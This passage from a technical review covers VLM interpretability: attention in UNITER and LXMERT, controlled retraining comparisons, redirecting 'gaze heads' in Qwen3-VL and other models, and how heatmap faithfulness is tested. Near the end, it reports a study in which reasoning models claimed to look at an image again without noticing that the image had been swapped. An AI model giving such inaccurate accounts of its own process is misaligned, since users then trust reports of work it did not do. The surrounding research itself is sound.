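In UNITER, the special token that summarizes the input paid more attention to text than to the image, especially in the middle layers. With random weights, it paid 28% of its attention to text and 66% to the image, since most of the tokens come from the image. The preference for text therefore comes from training. Cao and colleagues attribute this preference to both UNITER and LXMERT, but they measured it only in UNITER, because LXMERT's summary token cannot attend to image and text at the same time.

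They also looked for heads that carry information from text to image regions. In about 15% of UNITER's heads, at least one region put more than half of its attention on the text in most examples. LXMERT's cross-attention layers dedicate certain heads to this role, but nothing in UNITER's design requires such specialisation.

Probes were trained to pick the relation between two image regions, such as "wearing" or "holds", from 30 possibilities. The models differed most clearly when given a wrong caption.

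| | Features from the object detector | Last layer, right caption | Last layer, wrong caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNITER | 36.4% | 55.2% | 36.7% |
| LXMERT | 36.4% | 69.7% | 12.1% |

The probe's accuracy on LXMERT changed abruptly at the first layer in which image regions attend to text, rising to 67.8% with the right caption and falling to 13.2% with the wrong one. That layer has to mix caption information into the region features, even if the caption describes something else. UNITER's layers don't have to, and with a wrong caption the probe did about as well as on the original features. The gains with the right caption are weaker evidence of visual understanding, because the captions often state the relation the probe is supposed to identify.

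The design directly explains this result, but other differences between the models have several possible causes. For example, UNITER did better than LXMERT on all nine tests of linguistic knowledge, but its training started from the weights of the language model BERT, while LXMERT's did not.

### What remained after equal training

*Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* removed many of these other causes by training five fusion encoders, including UNITER and LXMERT, on the same 2.77 million image-caption pairs, with the same object detector, training tasks and settings. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, all five scored between 67.1% and 68.8%.

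The team then repeated each training run ten times with different random seeds. On several tasks, the scores of a single model varied by more than one percentage point. LXMERT's first run scored ten points below its average at finding the right caption for a photograph. Someone who had trained each model only once might have blamed LXMERT's dual-stream design for the low score.

The team compared the two designs by testing ViLBERT, another dual-stream model, against the three single-stream models. They left out LXMERT because it seemed to need longer training. After a correction for multiple tests, only one of the five measures, again caption retrieval, differed significantly. Most of the differences in the published results came from training data and settings.

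Individual models still differed on every task. The three single-stream models had the same layers and training, and differed only in how they turned words and image regions into their first vectors. One of them, VisualBERT, does not encode a region's position in the image, and it scored 69.7% at finding the object a phrase describes, compared with 71.9% for UNITER. How a model encodes its input can therefore matter more than how many streams it has.

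These results concern task scores rather than attention maps. Two models with equal scores can still distribute their attention differently, so equal training may not have removed the differences that Cao and colleagues found. The experiments also covered only small models with frozen object detectors, whose weights did not change during training.

### Gaze heads

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, compared decoder-based VLMs by changing where selected attention heads attend and checking whether the answer changes too. They used comic strips with six panels in a row, so it is easy to tell which part of the image an answer describes. Their main model, Qwen3-VL-8B, has 1,152 heads, with 32 in each of its 36 layers.

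To find the relevant heads, they asked about each panel of 500 strips in turn ("What is happening in the k-th panel from the left?"). For each head, they recorded how much attention the last token of the prompt paid to each panel. The averages form a 6 × 6 matrix, with a row for each panel in the question and a column for each panel that received attention. If Aₖⱼ is the attention on panel j when the question is about panel k, the gaze score is the average of the diagonal:

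gaze score = (A₁₁ + A₂₂ + … + A₆₆) / 6.

A head that puts half of its attention on whichever panel is named in the question scores 0.5. A head that always puts 60% of its attention on the first panel scores 0.1, and one that follows the question perfectly but spends only 1% of its attention on the image scores 0.01. A weakness of the score is that a head can get 0.15 by spreading 90% of its attention evenly over the strip, regardless of the question.

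Most heads scored 0.05 or less, while a few scored above 0.5. Gandikota and Bau call the top 100 "gaze heads", and these are mainly in layers 20 to 28. When the model described a strip panel by panel, these heads' attention moved along with the text. When the model was prompted to describe the panels in reverse order, their attention moved from right to left.

Gandikota and Bau then redirected the gaze heads. Before the softmax, they added a very large number to the scores of the visual tokens in a target panel and subtracted it from those in the other panels. For one strip, the model had originally answered that a dog goes on a camping adventure. With the gaze heads directed at the second panel, it answered that a person was paddling a boat, and with them directed at the sixth, it answered "A campfire."

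The test used 500 new six-panel strips with each panel as the target in turn, making 3,000 cases, and Claude Sonnet judged which panel each answer described. The answer matched the target in 83.1% of cases, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Redirecting 100 other heads from layers 20 to 35 gave 14.6%. Redirecting all 1,152 heads gave 0.9% because the output became nonsense. The added number also pulls attention away from the text, so no head could read the question properly.

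The contrast is less stark when the control heads come from the half of all heads with the lowest gaze scores, since redirecting those heads succeeded in 38.6% of cases. The gaze heads' success rate also varied from 64.7% to 83.1% across five wordings of the question, but they beat the main control by at least 50 percentage points with every wording.

Gandikota and Bau also switched the target every 50 tokens while the model was writing, and the descriptions closely followed the new order (rank correlation 0.87). In one example, the model kept numbering its descriptions 1, 2, 3, although their content came from other panels. Readers can try this in an online demo. The same heads also worked on photographs, where redirecting them to an object's box made the model name that object in 76.5% of cases, compared with 25.9% for other heads.

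### The same test on ten models

Gandikota and Bau repeated the search and the redirection on nine more models. For each one, the table shows how many redirected heads worked best, the success rate with those heads, and the success rate with the same number of other heads. Training updated the image encoder together with the language model in the first seven models, but left it frozen in the last three.

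| Model | Image encoder | Heads redirected | Gaze heads | Other heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Trained | 10 | 68.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Trained | 75 | 72.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Trained | 100 | 83.1% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Trained | 500 | 70.2% | 12.0% |
| Ovis1.5-8B | Trained | 100 | 68.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Trained | 90 | 66.2% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Trained | 140 | 62.7% | 31.0% |
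| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Frozen | 160 | 39.0% | 13.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Frozen | 100 | 35.3% | 26.7% |
| Bunny-3B | Frozen | 10 | 8.3% | 0.0% |

All seven models with trained encoders reached at least 62.7%, and none of the others exceeded 39.0%. Gandikota and Bau hypothesize that an encoder trained only to match whole images with captions may produce patch vectors that don't distinguish panels clearly enough, which leaves the language model without a clean set of tokens for a head to select. They suggest that if the encoder keeps learning along with the language model, its patch vectors can become more specific to their place in the image.

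Model size does not explain the split. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 reached 38.7%, almost the same as the larger version, while an InternVL3.5 model with only 2 billion parameters reached 64.0%.

Ovis and Bunny provide the most direct comparison because both start from the same image encoder, SigLIP-so400m. Ovis, which updates the encoder in two of its three training stages, reached 68.7%, while Bunny, which keeps it frozen, reached 8.3%. But the models also have different language models, sizes and connectors. Bunny's connector is a two-layer network, whereas Ovis converts patches using a learned visual vocabulary. Any of these differences could contribute to the result.

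Bunny's score is also hard to interpret because it is below chance. The evaluation counted an answer as a miss if it was nonsense or barely differed from the original. With ten redirected heads, about a quarter of Bunny's answers were nonsense, and stronger interventions often made it refuse to answer. The low score may therefore mean that the intervention disrupts Bunny, rather than that Bunny lacks heads that follow the panels.

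Subtracting the control makes the split less clear for other models. Gaze heads beat other heads by 32 points in InternVL3.5-8B and 25 points in LLaVA-1.5-13B, but by only 9 points in LLaVA-NeXT. A real test of the hypothesis would train the same model twice on the same data, freezing the encoder in only one run. Gandikota and Bau describe such an experiment but leave it to future work.

### Gaze heads only do the reading

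If redirecting a head changes the answer, the head can influence what the model describes, but it did not necessarily select the panel in the first place. In a follow-up, *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that select the panel in Qwen3-VL-8B.

One experiment used strips of panels that each contain a shape and a letter, with questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" It ran the model on two different strips and questions, then copied an internal value from the first run into the second. Suppose the answer is in panel 4 in the first run and in panel 2 in the second. If the second run then answers with the letter in its own panel 4, the copied value carried a location. If it answers with the letter from panel 4 of the first strip, the value carried the letter itself.

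With this method, they found a separate group of heads for each step. One group matches the word "star" to a panel while the model processes the question. A second carries the location to the position where the answer begins. A third reads the letter there, and a fourth determines the language of the answer. The table shows how many heads in each group are among the 100 gaze heads from the comic strips.

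| Step | Heads found | Among the 100 gaze heads | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the requested shape to a panel | 18 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Carry the location to the answer | 16 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Read the content of the panel | 32 | 23 | 2.8 |
| Set the language | 16 | 0 | 1.4 |

So the original gaze heads mostly carry out the reading step. An attention map from one of them shows where the model reads, but not how it selects that location.

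The 32 reading heads are not the only route either. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked them from the image at the position where the answer begins, the model still gave the right letter in 88.2% of cases, because tokens between the word "star" and the answer had also read it from the image. Blocking both routes left only 2.6% of answers intact. Redirection alone could not have revealed this backup, because it shows what happens when a head gets a new target, not when the head is missing.

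The follow-up also shows that head numbers do not carry over between models. The 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL both have 36 layers of 32 heads, so their summary plots could be overlaid. But when the team used the 8B model's list of gaze heads on the 4B model, copying those heads' queries moved the answer to the intended panel in only 56.0% of cases, compared with 75.5% for heads found in the 4B model itself. In the 2B model, which has a smaller grid of heads, the 8B list worked in 10.0% of cases and the model's own heads in 63.5%.

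To compare six model families, Gandikota and colleagues used tests that don't require finding specific attention heads. In one, they prevented all later tokens from attending to the word for the shape. Every model lost between 69% and 80% of its correct answers, so all six depend on information passed from that word to later tokens. In a second test, they copied the complete hidden state at the position where the answer begins from one run into another. The answer changed to the first run's panel in 65.5% to 84.0% of cases in four models, but in only 30.5% for Gemma-3-12B and 38.5% for Idefics3-8B (chance is 25%). Those two may spread the location over several tokens, so copying the state of one token would not transfer all of it.

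### Why the pictures are hard to compare

The models in the gaze-head experiment received different versions of each picture. The standard preparation for LLaVA-1.5, Ovis and InternVL scales the shorter side to a fixed size and keeps only the middle square, which removes about five of the six panels from a strip 1,536 pixels wide and 256 high. Gandikota and Bau squeezed the whole strip into a square instead. With 100 redirected heads, this raised LLaVA-1.5's success rate from 17.8% to 24.7%. Without the correction, the effect of cropping would have appeared in the table as a difference in attention.

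After the correction, the panels still had different shapes and token counts. The figures for Qwen3-VL follow from its 32 × 32 pixels per visual token.

| Model | Width × height of a panel (pixels) | Grid for the strip | Average tokens per panel | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 256 × 256 | 48 × 8 | 64 | 36 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56 × 336 | 24 × 24 | 96 | 40 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 75 × 448 | 16 × 16 | 43 | 36 |
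| Ovis1.5-8B | 64 × 384 | 27 × 27 | 122 | 32 |

The squeezing alone cannot explain LLaVA's low score, because Ovis and InternVL also received squeezed panels and scored much higher. But LLaVA's panels were the narrowest, and the experiment does not separate the effect of their width from the effect of LLaVA's frozen encoder.

Token counts also affect the heatmaps. If a head spreads half of its attention evenly over the strip, each visual token receives 0.20% in InternVL3.5 and 0.07% in Ovis. On a shared colour scale, InternVL's map would look almost three times as bright. Adding up the weights within each panel, as the gaze score does, solves this problem, but it works less well for models that cut an image into tiles. LLaVA-NeXT uses tiles alongside a smaller version of the whole image, so the same panel appears more than once, and it also adds special tokens to mark the ends of rows.

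A layer or head in one model has no natural counterpart in another. Layer 20 is more than halfway through Qwen3-VL-8B, but less than a third of the way through the 64 layers of the 32B version. Depth can be roughly compared as a fraction of each model's layers. Gandikota and Bau plotted it for five other model families, and the gaze heads were mostly in the second half. The number of heads to redirect is harder to standardize. Qwen3-VL-32B scored twice as high as LLaVA-NeXT when the best number was used for each, but redirecting 100 heads in every model would have given it 32.5%, below LLaVA-NeXT's 35.3%.

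Models with different architectures usually differ in training data and size too. This limited Amumo's comparison of CLIP-like models and LENS's comparison of LLaVA with Qwen3-VL.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) came closer to a controlled experiment by training small captioning models themselves. They paired each of two image encoders, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, with each of two decoders, a transformer and an LSTM (an older network that processes text one word at a time). All four models used the same training captions, vocabulary and settings, and divided every image into a 14 × 14 grid. This design makes it possible to separate the encoder's effect from the decoder's.

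The team compared the models' attention maps with the eye movements of 49 people who described the same 200 photographs. They expressed the models' agreement with people as a percentage of people's agreement with one another.

| Encoder | Decoder | General description | What a person in the photograph is attending to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | LSTM | 89.0% | 88.8% |
| Vision transformer | LSTM | 82.5% | 81.3% |
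| Convolutional | Transformer | 60.3% | 73.8% |
| Vision transformer | Transformer | 46.8% | 56.6% |

The decoder explained nearly five times as much of the variation as the encoder. The percentages sound higher than they are, because even two people's eye movements had a correlation of only about 0.25. The LSTM's maps had higher agreement, but they were diffuse and changed less between the two tasks than people's eye movements did. The transformers' maps were more concentrated and changed more.

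The models still differed in some ways. The vision transformer had about twice as many parameters as the convolutional network, although Christian and colleagues made roughly the same number trainable in each. The LSTM decoder produces one attention map per word, whereas the transformer decoder produces 32. They used the transformer head that agreed best with people, which favoured the transformer decoder, but it still did worse.

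Few researchers can retrain large VLMs this way. With existing models, they can at least make sure that each one receives the same content and can do the task before any intervention. In their follow-up, Gandikota and colleagues left LLaVA-OneVision and Idefics3 out of the tests on listing several letters because these models listed them correctly in only 18.5% and 3.5% of cases. At such low accuracy, a failed intervention would have revealed little about how the models keep track of a list.

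Researchers also need to search for the relevant heads separately in each model and use images not included in the final score to choose how many heads to include. Each model needs its own control heads, since the success rate for other heads ranged from 0% to 31% in the gaze-head experiment. Claims about a design rather than particular models require several training runs per design, because two runs of the same model can differ by more than two designs do.

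## How is a visual explanation tested against the model?

If the shirt scores highest in a heatmap for "yellow", covering the shirt should lower the model's probability of "yellow" more than covering an equal area of wall. Deletion and insertion tests check such predictions. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed both tests together with RISE, and the tests remain the usual way to compare heatmap methods.

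### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes pixels, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and records the model's score along the way. The pixels are usually painted grey or blurred. Suppose the probability of "yellow" starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 as the top 10%, 20% and 30% of the pixels are removed. The curve averages 0.7, 0.4 and 0.25 over the three steps, and the mean of these averages is 0.45. Researchers call this mean the area under the curve, and a low area is good. If removing random pixels instead gives probabilities of 0.85, 0.8 and 0.7, the area is 0.82, so the heatmap did much better than chance.

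An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the top-ranked pixels first. If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, the area is 0.55, and here a high area is good. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write the two areas for an image of N pixels as

deletion = (1/N) Σₖ f(image without its top k pixels),

insertion = (1/N) Σₖ f(blank image plus the top k pixels),

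where f is the model's score and k runs from 1 to N. Both areas depend only on the order of the pixels. A map that gives the shirt 0.51 and the wall 0.50 does as well as one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01, although the two look very different on screen.

Schinagl and colleagues trained a network to draw heatmaps for image classifiers by optimizing these two areas directly. Such maps should therefore score well on the same areas, and only a different test can show whether they are faithful more broadly.

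For a decoder-based VLM, the score is often the log-probability of the model's original answer. Shen rescales it so that the original photograph scores 1 and a blurred version scores 0. On this scale, restoring the top 5% of patches ranked by attention rollout gave an area of −0.089, so these patches made the answer less likely than the blurred image alone did.

### Masked images are unusual inputs

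A photograph with a grey hole in it is unlike almost anything in a model's training data. The probability of "yellow" may therefore fall because the shirt is missing or because the image is unfamiliar. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this objection in its definition of faithfulness. The explanation's scores must predict the effects of a given kind of change to the input, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in that way. By this standard, a deletion test with grey squares is valid only for a model trained on images with grey squares.

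One way to address this is to change what fills the deleted pixels. *AnswerMap* repeated its deletion test with blur instead of grey, and no method's result moved by more than 1.3 percentage points. Another way is to delete only a small share of the image. Liang and colleagues report results with 10%, 20% and 30% of the pixels removed, because with larger masks the strangeness of the image starts to dominate the result, and a score that is already very low can hardly fall further.

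The most useful check is a random control, which removes an equal area elsewhere. If grey squares in random places rarely change the answer, greyness alone cannot explain why greying the highlighted squares does. But the two removed areas can differ in shape. AnswerMap multiplies a row profile by a column profile, so its highest cells tend to form a block, which can hide a whole word, while random cells are scattered. Moving the same block to another part of the image would be a stricter control. *Attention Without Grounding* does something similar when it measures overlap, comparing the radiologists' boxes with shifted copies, boxes far away and boxes of random size.

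One result in *AnswerMap* suggests that the objection is partly right. Qwen3-VL-4B answers some questions about text in photographs correctly even when the whole image is removed. Yet hiding only the region that AnswerMap highlighted changed 22.0% of these answers, while hiding random regions changed 2.4%. Since the model didn't need the image to answer correctly, missing information can't fully explain the changes. The model may have misread what was left, for example half of a brand name.

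For text, some researchers soften the masking by keeping each word with a probability equal to its importance score, so a word with a score of 0.7 stays in 70% of the trials. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that this favours methods with high scores overall. A method that scores three words 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 keeps 2.4 of them on average, while one that scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 keeps 1.5. Huang and Chan therefore raise each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same number of words on average. A power of about 3.3 turns the first three scores into 0.71, 0.48 and 0.31, which also keeps 1.5 words. This makes the comparison fairer, but a dropped word still becomes a vector of zeros, so the inputs remain unusual.

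### When the words are enough

A deletion test can also give a bad score to a heatmap that marks exactly the right object. *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2026) gives the example of a photograph with the question "Is there a tennis racket?" Deleting the region that a person had marked as the racket hardly changed the model's confidence. If the model can answer from the question's wording alone, it needs no image region, and the deletion area stays near its worst value. The insertion area is just as uninformative, because the model's confidence is already high when the image is blank, so even a random map gets a near-perfect result.

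Ky and colleagues found that ranking the same methods by deleting parts of the image and by deleting parts of the text gave contradictory orders. They propose deleting from both at once. At each step, their score is

S = f(both parts gone) − f(image part gone) − f(text part gone) + f(everything present),

the same pattern of differences that Moeller and colleagues used for CLIP. They average it over all steps, do the same for insertion and take the mean of the two. Suppose the deleted parts are the shirt and the word "yellow". For a model that needs both, S is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. For a model in which each adds half, S is 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 0.

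If either part alone is enough, however, S is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, which is worse than the 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0 for a map that highlights an irrelevant patch and an irrelevant word. The new score is therefore also too low for a faithful map when image and text are interchangeable, and it is best suited to questions that need both.

Ky and colleagues used it to compare eight methods on three VLMs and three datasets. They fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that separates the effect of the method from differences between the VLMs and datasets. The best method was AttnLRP, which passes relevance backwards through the layers using special rules for attention. Its coefficient was 0.029, compared with 0.008 for Token Activation Map (TAM) and another method designed for VLMs. The comparison could not include methods that explain only the image, such as EAGLE.

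### Blank images, swapped images and random weights

Some checks test whether a heatmap depends on what it should. If a method draws the same map for "the truck on the left" when the photograph is replaced with a blank image, the map comes from the query or from a bias, such as one towards the centre. *AnswerMap* reports a completely flat map for a blank image, but this result was inevitable because identical blank strips receive identical probabilities.

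Its second check is more informative. The team computed the map on a different photograph but compared it with the location the model had pointed to in the original. Agreement fell to chance, so the good results on matching photographs do not come from a general bias toward certain positions.

Another test is to replace the model's learned weights with random numbers. If the map hardly changes, it cannot reflect anything the model learned. Gradient-based methods are good candidates for this test because, as Schinagl and colleagues note, they can favour low-level features such as edges. A map that outlines the shirt looks convincing, but a method that only picks out edges would produce the same outline for an untrained network. Cao and colleagues used random weights to show that UNITER's preference for text came from training. *AnswerMap* does not include this test, though a method that uses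 only a model's answers would have little to work with if those answers were gibberish.

Passing these checks is a minimum. A map can change with the image and the weights and still highlight the wrong region.

### Overlap with regions that people marked

Many studies score a heatmap by how well it matches an outline or box that people drew. This measures plausibility, since the marked area shows where people expect the evidence to be. In one of Shen's examples, the model was asked what type of court a photograph showed and correctly answered clay. People looked at the player, while the heatmap highlighted the orange surface and the lines. In another example, people looked at a boat, while the heatmap highlighted the oars and the splash. Both heatmaps fail on overlap scores, although the evidence they highlight is at least as good as what people looked at.

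Gong and colleagues rewarded overlap when training a model with seven billion parameters, and the share of the map inside the box rose from 19.3% to 30.1%. To show that the answers now depend more on the boxed regions, they would need to run a deletion test before and after training.

Overlap and effect on the output often go together, because people tend to look at what matters. Shen put maps of human attention through the deletion and insertion tests, and they beat every computed heatmap. This is a problem for the tests, because a record of where people looked contains no information about the model's computation. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports a similar result for image classifiers, where masks optimized to preserve one vision transformer's prediction retained most of their effect on another model. A good deletion or insertion score shows that the region matters to the model,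 but a method can find such regions without tracing how the model used them.

*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) makes overlap more meaningful by selecting which cases to test. It starts with yes-or-no questions about findings that experts had marked on X-rays, edits the marked region, and keeps only the cases in which the edit shows that the model's answer depends on that region. In these cases, a heatmap that misses the marked region has missed something the model used. The results don't cover the discarded cases, which include those where the model relied on something the experts had not marked.

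### AnswerMap's comparison on Qwen3-VL-4B

*AnswerMap* compared its method with several others in two tests. The deletion test used 400 questions from TextVQA, a collection of questions about text in photographs. For each question that Qwen3-VL-4B answered correctly, the team reduced every heatmap to an 8 × 8 grid, painted the eight highest-scoring cells grey in the photograph and asked the question again.

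The agreement test used 800 descriptions of objects. The model had to give the coordinates of each object's centre, and the team checked whether the heatmap was high at that point. They used two scores, NSS and AUC. NSS is how many standard deviations the map's value at the point is above the map's mean. For example, a value of 0.35 on a map with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 gives an NSS of 1.5. AUC is the probability that the map gives the cell containing the point a higher value than a random cell. Chance level is 0 for NSS and 0.5 for AUC.

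| Method | Correct TextVQA answers changed | NSS | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap, 8 × 8 | 53.4% | 1.36 | 0.824 |
| Occlusion | 48.8% | 1.04 | 0.649 |
| Chefer relevance | 36.8% | 0.33 | 0.656 |
| TAM | 33.2% | 0.77 | 0.693 |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | −0.22 | 0.380 |
| Attention rollout | 9.5% | −0.16 | 0.457 |
| Random | 8.2% | −0.05 | 0.486 |

AnswerMap came first on all three measures, but its developers also designed the test. AnswerMap and occlusion produce maps directly on the test's 8 × 8 grid, while the other maps lose detail when converted to it. The paper gives no confidence intervals. With 400 questions, chance alone can move each percentage by about five points, so AnswerMap's 4.6-point lead over occlusion is uncertain, but its lead over attention is not. On three other models, AnswerMap changed only 0.4 to 0.8 points more answers than occlusion did. The two methods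 are practically tied on this test, and AnswerMap's clearer advantage is that it needs less computation.

The agreement test may favour AnswerMap for another reason. Asking whether each strip contains an object is close to asking where the object is, which is also the question in the pointing prompt. A heatmap that shows which evidence led to an answer need not peak at an object's centre. For example, the evidence may be the lines on a clay court, which are far from the player's centre.

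Attention did badly on the 4B model. The label "best layer" can mislead, because that layer scores below the last layer on both agreement measures (the last layer has −0.15 and 0.464). It scores higher on a third measure, the correlation between the coordinates of the map's centre and those of the point. On that measure, Chefer relevance (0.71) also beats AnswerMap's 8 × 8 map (0.67). In Qwen3-VL-8B, attention from the best layer was above chance and the strongest of the alternatives, with an NSS of 0.33, so the 4B result does not show that attention does badly in general.

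*Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared maps built from attention weights in Qwen and Gemma models with human eye movements. The maps were a worse match for where people looked than the models' own answers about where people would look.

*AnswerMap* also gave the model a close-up of the highlighted region. This raised accuracy on 500 questions from 91.6% to 92.4%, while a random close-up lowered it to 89.0%. Of the 42 questions the model had originally got wrong, the highlighted close-up corrected 21 (50%) and the random one corrected 16 (38%), so much of the benefit on those questions came from seeing any close-up at all.

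### Do the rankings agree?

Shen ran deletion and insertion tests on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and Gong and colleagues ran them on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The table shows the results for 30% of the image. The results from Gong and colleagues are for photograph captions. Shen averages the curve up to 30%, while Gong and colleagues report the value at 30%, so only the order within each column is comparable.

| Method | Shen, deletion (lower is better) | Shen, insertion (higher is better) | Gong, deletion | Gong, insertion |
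|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.723 | 0.249 | 0.735 | 0.160 |
| Attention rollout | 0.901 | 0.133 | 0.585 | 0.384 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.782 | 0.251 | 0.783 | 0.280 |
| Chefer relevance, all layers | 0.896 | 0.194 | – | – |
| Chefer relevance, last 12 layers | 0.719 | 0.321 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | – | – | 0.529 | 0.457 |
| TAM | – | – | 0.733 | 0.452 |
| The study's own method | 0.617 | 0.424 | 0.503 | 0.452 |
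| Human attention | 0.589 | 0.502 | – | – |

The studies rank the methods differently. Rollout was the worst method in Shen's test and did only slightly better than random regions in AnswerMap's, but it did much better than raw attention in the test by Gong and colleagues. Chefer relevance over all layers was much better than attention in AnswerMap's deletion test and much worse in Shen's. Depth may explain part of that reversal, since Shen's model has 64 layers in which noise can build up and AnswerMap's has 36. But the studies also differ in their questions, the length of the answers, how they average attention over layers, and what they measure.

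In each of these studies, including the one by Liang and colleagues, the study's own method wins at least one test. On Qwen2-VL-2B, removing the 30% of pixels each method ranked highest lowered the log-probability of a word by 2.40 for their method and 2.18 for TAM. The word's probability typically fell to about 9% of its original value with their method and 11% with TAM. Differences of this size can easily depend on settings, and people usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals.

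One ranking did recur, with AttnLRP beating TAM in both the comparison by Ky and colleagues, who were not proposing a heatmap method of their own, and the deletion test by Gong and colleagues. The ranking reversed when Liang and colleagues measured overlap with object outlines on Qwen2-VL-2B, where TAM averaged 27.4% and AttnLRP 9.9%. The models and images differ between the studies, but one would expect this reversal if the methods that best match an object's outline are not always the ones that best find the pixels affecting the output. Someone who needs a faithful map of a particular model is better off running a deletion test on that model than choosing the top-ranked method from a published table.

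### Faithfulness varies with the input

All these scores are averages over many images, and an average can hide two very different groups. According to the summary in *AnswerMap*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous* that the faithfulness of attention varies from input to input, and that often none of the regions a model attends to is necessary on its own. For example, the truck has the same number painted in two places, so neither place is necessary on its own, even if the attention map correctly shows both.

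A method with an average score of 50% may therefore be right about half of the images and wrong about the rest, or it may score about 50% on every image. Reporting the spread of scores would distinguish these cases, as would reporting separate results for questions that need the image and questions that don't.

Attention can pass a deletion test by a wide margin. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) presents a model with a component that uses attention to select image regions. The model scored 83.8% on the small-object questions in V*. Hiding random regions lowered the score to 77.7%, and hiding the regions the component attended to lowered it to 36.5%. In this model, attention determines which regions the model reasons with, whereas the maps in the other tests come from layers with many other functions.

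An explanation can also be stable without being faithful to the model. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) examined attention in an audio model that detects fake speech. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the recordings, the average attention map hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.993). They then removed layers one at a time. In one of two kinds of test, the layers with more attention mattered more (a correlation of 0.62), but in the other, attention was not a reliable guide to a layer's importance.

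Whether an explanation is faithful to the model is separate from whether the model's answer is correct. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) measured how concentrated attention was in three families of VLMs. Across 3,090 cases, the correlation between concentration and correctness was 0.001 (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036). Yet hiding the top 30% of patches lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points, so the models did need those patches. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes one way this can happen, in which a model attends to the right region but gives it the wrong attribute. If a model wrongly says a shirt is blue, a heatmap that highlights the shirt may still be faithful.

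### Testing whether two models differ

A fair test of whether Qwen3-VL relies more on a shirt itself than LLaVA-1.5 does when asked about its colour gives both models the same photographs and questions, and hides the same region, the area inside the shirt's outline. Choosing the region from each model's own heatmap would confuse how much the model depends on a region with how well the heatmap locates it. For example, AnswerMap's deletions changed 53.4% of answers in Qwen3-VL-4B and 45.8% in the 30-billion-parameter version. The larger model may depend less on any one region, or the maps may have located the important region less well.

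The next step is to estimate how much of the difference could be chance. Suppose that, out of 200 photographs, hiding the shirt changes the answer in 120 for one model and 100 for the other, a difference of ten percentage points. If these were separate sets of photographs, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 20 points. But they are the same photographs, so it matters where the models disagree. If both answers changed in 90 photographs, only the first model's answer changed in 30 and only the second's in 10. The standard error of the difference is then

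√(30 + 10 − (30 − 10)²/200) / 200 = 0.031,

and the interval narrows to between 4 and 16 points. Several questions about one photograph do not count as independent cases, so the calculation should treat each photograph as a unit.

This interval covers only the choice of photographs, so it supports a claim about two particular sets of weights. A claim that one design or training method makes models rely more on clothing requires several training runs of each, with different random seeds, as LXMERT's unlucky first run showed. For large models that nobody outside the company can retrain, the evidence usually supports only a claim about the particular weights tested.

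Held-out data matters because these studies involve many choices. If none of Qwen3-VL-8B's 1,152 attention heads differed from its counterpart in another model, a test at the usual 5% threshold would still flag about 58, and only a second set of images would show that these were chance results. *AnswerMap* chose the layer for its attention baseline using 200 of the 800 examples it later used for scoring. That overlap could only help the baseline, but the same shortcut would inflate a team's results if applied to the method it was promoting.

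An intervention then tests whether the proposed cause of the difference affects the output, as redirecting the gaze heads did. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) shows how much such a test depends on its controls. It stops a group of heads from attending to the image while the model answers a four-option question about what the image shows. It repeats this with an image that matches none of the options, then subtracts the second drop in probability from the first. If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.80 with the matching image and from 0.26 to 0.25 with the other, the result is 0.15 − 0.01 = 0.14.

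The subtraction was meant to cancel out general damage to the model, but the second drop was always close to zero, probably because the model's confidence was already low. Random groups of heads therefore served as the real control. The selected heads scored 0.125, while whole layers, heads that mostly attend to sinks, and random groups of 200 or 400 heads scored at most 0.025.

Some model families include both a version that reasons at length before answering and one that doesn't. *Where VLMs Look, and What They Miss* (2026), a senior thesis at Princeton, compares visual attention in such pairs. The two versions have the same architecture, so their layers, heads and image grids correspond, which removes many of the obstacles to comparing their attention maps.

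*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts by replacing the image partway through and checking whether a model that claimed to look at it again noticed the change. The reasoning models were nearly three times as vulnerable to the swap, and larger models did no better. The models went back to using the image when the user told them to look again, but not when they wrote a similar sentence themselves. Attention to the visual tokens also rose substantially only after the user's instruction, so in this experiment the attention weights and the behaviour changed together.

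## Do visual explanations help people judge a model?

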